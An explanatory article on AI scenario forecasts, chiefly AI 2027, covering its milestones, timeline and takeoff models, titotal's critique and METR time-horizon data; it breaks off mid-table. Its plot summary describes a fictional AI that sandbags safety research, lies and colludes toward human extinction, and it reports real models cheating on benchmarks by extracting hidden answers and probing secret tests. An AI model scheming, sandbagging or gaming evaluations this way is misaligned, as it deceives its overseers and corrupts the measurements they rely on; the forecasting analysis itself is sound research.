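# Scenario forecasts of transformative AI and how they shape research priorities

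## What scenario forecasts of AI are

A scenario forecast of AI is a detailed, dated story that presents a plausible or likely path for the development of artificial intelligence. It usually covers the next few years, month by month or year by year, and describes what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves do. The subject is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The story is normally based on two estimates. The first is a timeline, which estimates when AI will reach a stated capability, nearly always the automation of coding, and is best given as a probability distribution. The second is the speed of takeoff, or how long it takes to get from the automation of coding to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

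*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario forecast of AI. It follows a fictional American company from mid-2025, through the automation of its own research, to two alternative endings. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

People who work on AI safety read scenario forecasts partly to decide what to work on, and the writers hope they will. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the motive in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said that many people talked about an AI takeover, but hardly anyone had worked out in detail what one would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with and helps readers who find it convincing set priorities.

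### Forecast, plan or recommendation

Readers easily mix up scenario forecasts with some neighbouring kinds of writing, and the mix-ups matter because each kind is open to different objections.

Scenario forecasts are most similar to probability forecasts of a single event. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" (defined below). Lifland's median, the year by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and his interval ran from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. These figures cover only that one event, whereas a scenario has to pick one date from the range and add other events, such as a theft, a vote and an election.

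Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to be right as a whole. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and AI 2027 has far more than ten. AI 2027 tries to depict the most likely outcome on large matters, such as misalignment and government involvement, and fills in the rest with specifics that were expected to be wrong. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI.

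The group also could not simply choose the most likely event at every step. In an example of Lifland's, each month has a 3% chance of something startling. A quiet month is always the most likely, so a story built this way would contain no surprises, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland now thinks the group probably included too few surprises.

Scenario forecasts differ from planning scenarios, which Shell's planners made famous in the 1970s. In scenario planning, a company or an army writes several stories that differ on the big uncertainties, deliberately attaches no probabilities to them, and looks for a plan that survives all of them. Being unlikely is therefore a fair objection to a forecast but not to a planning scenario. AI 2027 draws a little on the planning tradition, since Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military gaming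 out a war over Taiwan. But it is a forecast, because they state that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they want people to be able to judge years later who was right.

A story can also describe a path that its writers want the world to take. The same group later published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*. AI 2027 is not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say so several times, presumably because one of its endings is terrible and the other much better, so readers might take the better one as advice.

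### Agents, compute and the ladder of milestones

The forecasts share much of their vocabulary. An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by itself over many steps, such as browsing websites or writing and running code, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and have their fictional company building data centres able to train a model with 10<sup>28</sup>, which is 500 times as much. (They round it up to a thousand.)

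Better algorithms and better data get more capability out of the same chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by those gains. If new methods reach last year's performance with a tenth of the computation, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP under the old methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that, at the time of writing, algorithms accounted for about half of AI progress and more compute for the other half. The distinction matters for takeoff because AI that does research can quickly improve algorithms but cannot quickly produce more chips.

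The forecasts mark progress by a series of milestones. The table briefly defines each milestone and gives the date when AI 2027 reaches it in its darker ending.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in AI 2027, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Not one of its milestones |
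| Superhuman coder | AI that does the best engineer's coding 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers, on 5% of the company's compute | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that matches the best human AI researcher at the whole job, with the same speed and number of copies | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
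| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The two coding milestones are easy to confuse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the nonprofit behind AI 2027, describes the automated coder as the full automation of coding. An AI meets the test if a company forced to choose would give up its engineers rather than the AI. The test doesn't specify a speed, a price or a number of copies.

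The definition of a superhuman coder specifies all of them. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents on a twentieth of its compute. Each agent would finish in one hour a coding task that would take the best engineer 30 hours. This compares how quickly they finish tasks, not how fast the AI "thinks". A company could have an automated coder for some time before it had a superhuman one, so a date forecast for the first can't be used as a date for the second.

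Neither milestone requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. The superhuman AI researcher is the first milestone that does. The two milestones above it are defined by how far they exceed human skill. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, places the superintelligent AI researcher twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median, on a logarithmic scale of skill. Superintelligence extends roughly the same idea to every cognitive task. Nobody has built such a scale, and a company would find it much easier to agree that it had a superhuman coder than that it had reached either of the top two milestones.

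### Why coding comes first

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the research that improves AI software into two activities. Experiment selection means coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means writing the code, running it and monitoring it. They expect AI to automate implementation first, mostly because training data for it is easier to get. A great deal of code already exists, and more training material is easy to produce because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. No comparable test exists for whether an experiment was worth running. They add that the AI systems of early 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

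In AI 2027, the leading company's strategy is to train its models on AI research tasks, because the first company to automate its own research pulls ahead of its rivals.

Coding matters more to these forecasts than other jobs AI might take over, because AI that writes research code speeds up the research that produces the next AI, which writes research code better still. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can put an improved algorithm into its next training run almost at once, while an improved chip design has to wait for factories. They call the extreme case a software-driven intelligence explosion, a vast improvement in AI within months or years that comes mainly from using compute more efficiently. But somebody still has to choose the experiments, which take time to run on a limited stock of chips, so making coding a hundred times faster speeds up research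 as a whole by far less.

The order of events in a scenario is also a judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one, in which case the step between the two would take no time. Their main reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation from robotics that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This makes any ranking of tasks by difficulty suspect.

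### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He had planned to continue it until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but stopped before reaching that point. Its predictions held up better than most people would have guessed, which is a large part of why readers took his next scenario seriously. Kokotajlo later did scenario planning at OpenAI, then left and called for more openness from the leading AI companies.

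Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It is more a long argument with charts than a story. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the trend in effective compute and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected automated AI research to lead quickly from there to superintelligence, with the US government becoming involved along the way. "Situational Awareness" already contains the main parts of the AI 2027 plot, without the month-by-month dates.

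AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be readable. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative. It also named three existing stories by other people that would have earned the prize, including "AI and Leviathan" and "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years".

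### The plot of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their leading company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and call its Chinese rival DeepCent. In their scenario, AI agents in 2025 are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI's help. In mid-2026 China, which is short of chips, starts to bring its AI companies into one national effort.

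In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has the file can run the model. An appendix describes the theft in some detail. The spies use an insider's credentials to access 25 servers and copy 4% of the 2.5-terabyte file from each, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. From then on, OpenBrain's Chinese rival DeepCent is only months behind, and this becomes an objection to every later argument for caution at OpenBrain.

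OpenBrain reaches the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027 with Agent-3, and soon makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Its successor, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it, because training rewarded success at hard tasks but could reward honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 holds back on the safety research that might expose it and plans to make the next model loyal to itself. The company's safety team finds signs of this, though no proof, and writes a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The government then sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

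In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. Agent-5 is charming and extremely useful, and officials come to depend on it. In 2028 it directs the building of a robot economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty built around a jointly designed successor that serves neither country. By mid-2030 that successor kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in its way.

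In the slowdown ending, the vote is again 6–4, but this time for slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the memory link between the copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then builds models that reason in plain English, so that people can read what they are planning. The first of these speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the President uses emergency powers to fold rival companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and, unlike in the other ending, does what its overseers want. China's superintelligence doesn't obey its overseers, and the two systems make a deal that bypasses the Chinese government. Most people end up rich and comfortable, and a very small group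 controls the AI.

The slowdown delays development by only four months. Lifland said on AXRP that the group tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment needed a longer pause, but could not make the geopolitics believable. He agreed that the published ending needs more luck than anyone should count on. The two endings are therefore different sorts of claim. The group reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, whereas for the slowdown ending it assumed success and considered what that might look like.

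### Why 2027, when the medians were later

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to be the year its authors expected AGI. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues corrected this in a note on the website, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The mode and median differ when a distribution is lopsided. Forecasts of an invention usually are, because it cannot arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder is lopsided in the same way, with a median four years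 after the early end of his interval and more than twenty years before the late end.

That median, 2030, was three years later than the date in the story he helped to write. Kokotajlo's own median had been about 2027 when the work began, but it had moved later by the time of publication, and moving the plot back to match would have required a lot of rewriting. Keeping the original date was defensible, since a most likely year is a reasonable setting for a story. But it is a weak basis for saying what will happen by then, because even the most likely year has an 82% chance of being wrong on the made-up figures above.

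## Estimating when AI will automate coding

AI 2027 took its most likely year for the arrival of a superhuman coder from two simulations built by Lifland and Jurkovic. Both use the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They also depend on guesses about how fast that length will grow and how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's engineers. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to determine the date by extrapolation.

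### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed describing an AI system by its time horizon, because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

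The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. (For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.) METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its simplest form the curve is

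p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which fits b = 1. On that curve it would complete a four-hour task one time in five.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

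The people whom METR times also start each task with little background, like new hires. On problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. A task that METR rates at one hour would therefore often take an experienced employee much less time.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. From 2024 onwards it doubled about every three and a half months, though that figure is based on few models. After considering these and other trends, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

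### Extending the trend

The time-horizon-extension method estimates what horizon a superhuman coder needs and when the trend will reach it. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and its testers are slower than insiders, so he raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, at 80% success. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the upper figure is so high because Lifland wasn't sure METR's tasks were a good proxy for real life. An AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on them to manage a few months of work at a real company.

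Jurkovic, who worked at METR, put the required time horizon at only a month and a half. METR's human testers reached a horizon of only about 90 minutes because they tended to give up on long tasks. AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before it reached a horizon of years.

A calculation with the middle estimates illustrates the method. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Reaching 20,000 hours requires an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months (exponential growth), this takes 73 months, until April 2031. If doubling times shrink by 10% with each doubling, starting from 4.5 months (superexponential growth), it takes 37 months, until April 2028. Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45% chance and gave the remaining 10% to a pattern in which each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, which gives a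 date of 2039.

The superexponential date depends surprisingly little on the requirement. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9<sup>n</sup> approaches zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of the requirement. One month earlier, it is more than nine million work-years. The table gives the waiting time from March 2025 for three requirements.

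| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104 months (November 2033) | 41 months (August 2028) |

Disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast by years if growth is exponential, but if growth is superexponential, raising the requirement from a month and a half to 1,200 years delays the forecast date by only 12 months.

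This calculation uses the middle inputs and leaves out the simulation's adjustments. In the simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic drew most of the inputs from ranges. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than those they have released. They also let progress speed up as AI took over more of the research, which largely explains why Lifland's simulated median, August 2027, is earlier than either of his dates in the table.

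### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps method much more because it considers each obstacle separately instead of accounting for them all with one very long time horizon. The method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research engineering tasks, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. People who spent eight hours on each task had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the tasks, dropping one because a model could do well at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

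The forecasters counted RE-Bench as saturated when an AI averaged a score of 1.5, which they thought was about the level of the best human. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026. But AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, because the tasks are short, come with a scoring function and require little knowledge of a large codebase. So each forecaster estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI would need to close each remaining gap.

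| Gap | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
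| Specialization | The exact projects inside AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These are medians in months. Adding them gives about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation then shortened these totals to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

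### The results, and why FutureSearch came out later

Lifland and Jurkovic reported medians and 80% intervals for each method. They also gave an overall forecast that accounted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| Forecast of the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
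| Time-horizon-extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |
| Overall, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch's dates are later almost entirely because its forecasters expected the gaps after the time-horizon gap to take longer to close. Their medians for those gaps add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. They used the same saturation date for RE-Bench as Lifland, and they expected AI to close the time-horizon gap sooner than he did.

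The largest disagreement is about working without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. A good part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting settings and seeing whether the score improved, which doesn't work without a score. At a real company, an AI would also have to understand dozens of people whose aims are unclear and keep changing. FutureSearch thought an AI working on a large codebase might need to understand a million lines to make the necessary changes, and that producing enough artificial training data of that complexity could be very hard.

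Lifland gave a smaller estimate for feedback because his intuition was that long projects already contain many vague parts, so an AI that can do them will have learned most of what it needs. He acknowledged, as evidence against this, that he and others had repeatedly been surprised by progress on tasks that are easy to check, and had then seen less real-world effect than they expected.

### Does each doubling get easier?

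The strongest argument for superexponential growth comes from how people handle long projects. A good programmer uses the same general skills on projects of different lengths, such as breaking the work into parts, remembering what she has tried and changing the plan when something fails. The AI Futures Project argued that once AI acquires these skills, length should matter less and less. Going from a horizon of one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both multiply the horizon by roughly the same amount.

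An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable argument that a bend will come, but it gives little indication of when the bend will start or how sharp it will be. The argument also doesn't quite fit METR's definition, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a person would. If an AI's success rate still falls a little as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite, as it did for METR's human testers.

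The data only weakly support the idea that AI time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. Horizons had doubled faster since 2024, but METR thought this could be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether doublings get easier. It refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose by a nearly constant amount per doubling outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much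 easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may be models crossing that easy stretch. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of roughly six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's curve shows no obvious sign of doublings getting easier. But METR has few tasks longer than a working day, so this doesn't refute the argument, which is mostly about tasks that take weeks, months or years.

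### titotal's critique and the reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code of both simulations and published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point, so even an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach Lifland's 10 work-years in under 45 months. A Reddit user had tried this starting point in the full simulation, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the reduction at 10% instead of giving it a range, even though few inputs affected the result more.

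Lifland replied to the nanosecond example that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon. Anyone who starts the model at 15 nanoseconds should also lower that chance, because the reasons to expect such growth are stronger at long horizons. This is a fair defence of the forecast for AI as it stood in 2025, but it doesn't justify the 10%, and titotal was right that the original write-up gave little justification for it.

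Another objection was that the "exponential" branch was superexponential, because Lifland and Jurkovic let AI speed up research in every branch. When titotal ran their formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. Removing the speed-up, titotal found, moved Lifland's median in the benchmarks-and-gaps method about four years later.

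titotal also showed how little the historical data could settle. METR had only 11 data points, and two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted them almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. And the logistic curve for RE-Bench never entered the simulation at all, because the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices, but he agreed to make this clearer. He also agreed that a popular graph of the AI 2027 trend didn't represent the model, after comparing it with actual runs.

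Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but disagreed with titotal's overall verdict. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also thought their forecast was, unfortunately, the best anyone had made, and they invited others to do better. At first they said the criticisms wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited this to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

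The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. titotal offered no alternative forecast and thought people should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo thought people need a best guess even when the evidence is poor. The critique greatly weakens the case that the curves are independent evidence for 2027. It does much less to show that 2027 was implausible, and several of titotal's own example curves reached a superhuman coder by then.

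### The May 2025 changes and the interpolation bug

Lifland revised both simulations before titotal's critique appeared. The changes are dated 7 May, and he credited them to suggestions from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon-extension simulation, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation.

Most of the delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the first of those medians and 8 to the second. Lifland also let runs switch to superexponential growth partway through, instead of fixing the type of growth at the start. Only a quarter of runs now start superexponential, and the chance of switching rises as horizons get longer. This change added five months under time-horizon-extension but made almost no difference under benchmarks-and-gaps, where the horizon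 is only one of several gaps. He also used a range for the 10% reduction, which moved each median by about a month.

titotal found the delayed switch odd, since it gave up the recent speed-up in METR's data as evidence and relied entirely on the argument that long tasks are alike. But if the reason for expecting a bend is that AI will learn to plan, a bend that starts at longer horizons fits the reason better than one that starts in March 2025.

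In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that had made the original forecast too early. It affected the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than with human researchers alone. They meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speed-up, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the result should have been 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87, but the code gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. The simulation therefore greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which made the median about nine months earlier.

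They also corrected Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. He had estimated about seven months for that gap, but the same data, handled properly, would have given 0.7 to 1.9 years. Both mistakes are much smaller than the width of the forecasters' own intervals, but they matter for the title year because they made the superhuman coder look closer than the stated assumptions implied.

### What METR could measure in 2026

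The AI Futures Project has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). But during 2026, the best models became too capable for the suite to measure well.

In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, under the name Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Both rates are at least as fast as the doubling every 4.5 months (137 days) in the AI 2027 forecast. Changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, so growth since 2023 looked about 20% faster than on the old suite.

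Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Within weeks, this made it hard to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that by March Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. She thought her forecast had been much too cautious, but she didn't take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

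Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3. This isn't serious for a forecast like Lifland's, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or between five and six months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which is more worrying because it could distort the doubling time itself.

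Cheating can change the result by much more. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

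| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart. At 4.5 months per doubling, that gap equals over 20 months of progress, and it comes entirely from a decision about scoring. METR regarded none of the figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals.

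In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to FutureSearch's view that working without clear feedback would be a large, separate obstacle.

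AI companies have also begun to publish their models' success rates on the companies' own research work, which is closer to what the forecast is about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. Lifland had already allowed for a factor of 20 when he converted six months of real work into 10 years on METR's scale. Raising that factor to 40 would add one doubling, or 4.5 months. But the essay also argues that the gap is widening, which would affect the forecast much more. If the horizon took 9 months to double instead of 4.5, the 73-month wait in the exponential case would become 147 months.

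OpenAI's own figures leave it unclear which growth rate to use. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves drawn through each month's two figures put the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. These estimates are very rough, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of tasks measured. The difference matters because Lifland and Jurkovic require 80% success. METR has generally found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but if they don't on real research work, a doubling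 time taken from the 50% horizon would make the superhuman coder look too close.

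## Estimating how much automated coding speeds up AI research

The timelines forecast ends when a company has a superhuman coder, and AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts from there. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and their median estimate was that the company would reach superintelligence about a year later. In that year AI would have to do research that they thought would take people more than a century, so the forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research.

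### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI's help or more chips. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier, which is 5 if a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

The multiplier compares AI and people working on the same problems at the same stage. The remaining improvements will be harder to find, so a multiplier of 25 doesn't mean that AI improves 25 times faster than it does today. As an extreme example, Lifland said on AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits. The original timelines simulations incorrectly modeled an AI that doubled the speed of research as doubling the growth rate of software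 efficiency. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake by including the growing difficulty in its human-only times.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

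The last column is a calculation from the middle estimates. The multiplier rises during each step because the AI improves along the way, and the forecast has it rise exponentially. If the multiplier is a at the start of a step and b at the end, it equals a × (b/a)<sup>x</sup> when a share x of the work is complete. Adding up the time over a step that would take people H years gives

calendar time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a).

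The first step takes (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The three steps add up to 0.85 years, so research that would take humans alone 118 years takes about 10 months. The published simulation, which draws the human-only times from ranges, gives a median of 13 months.

Changing the multipliers shows which of them matter.

| Assumption | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
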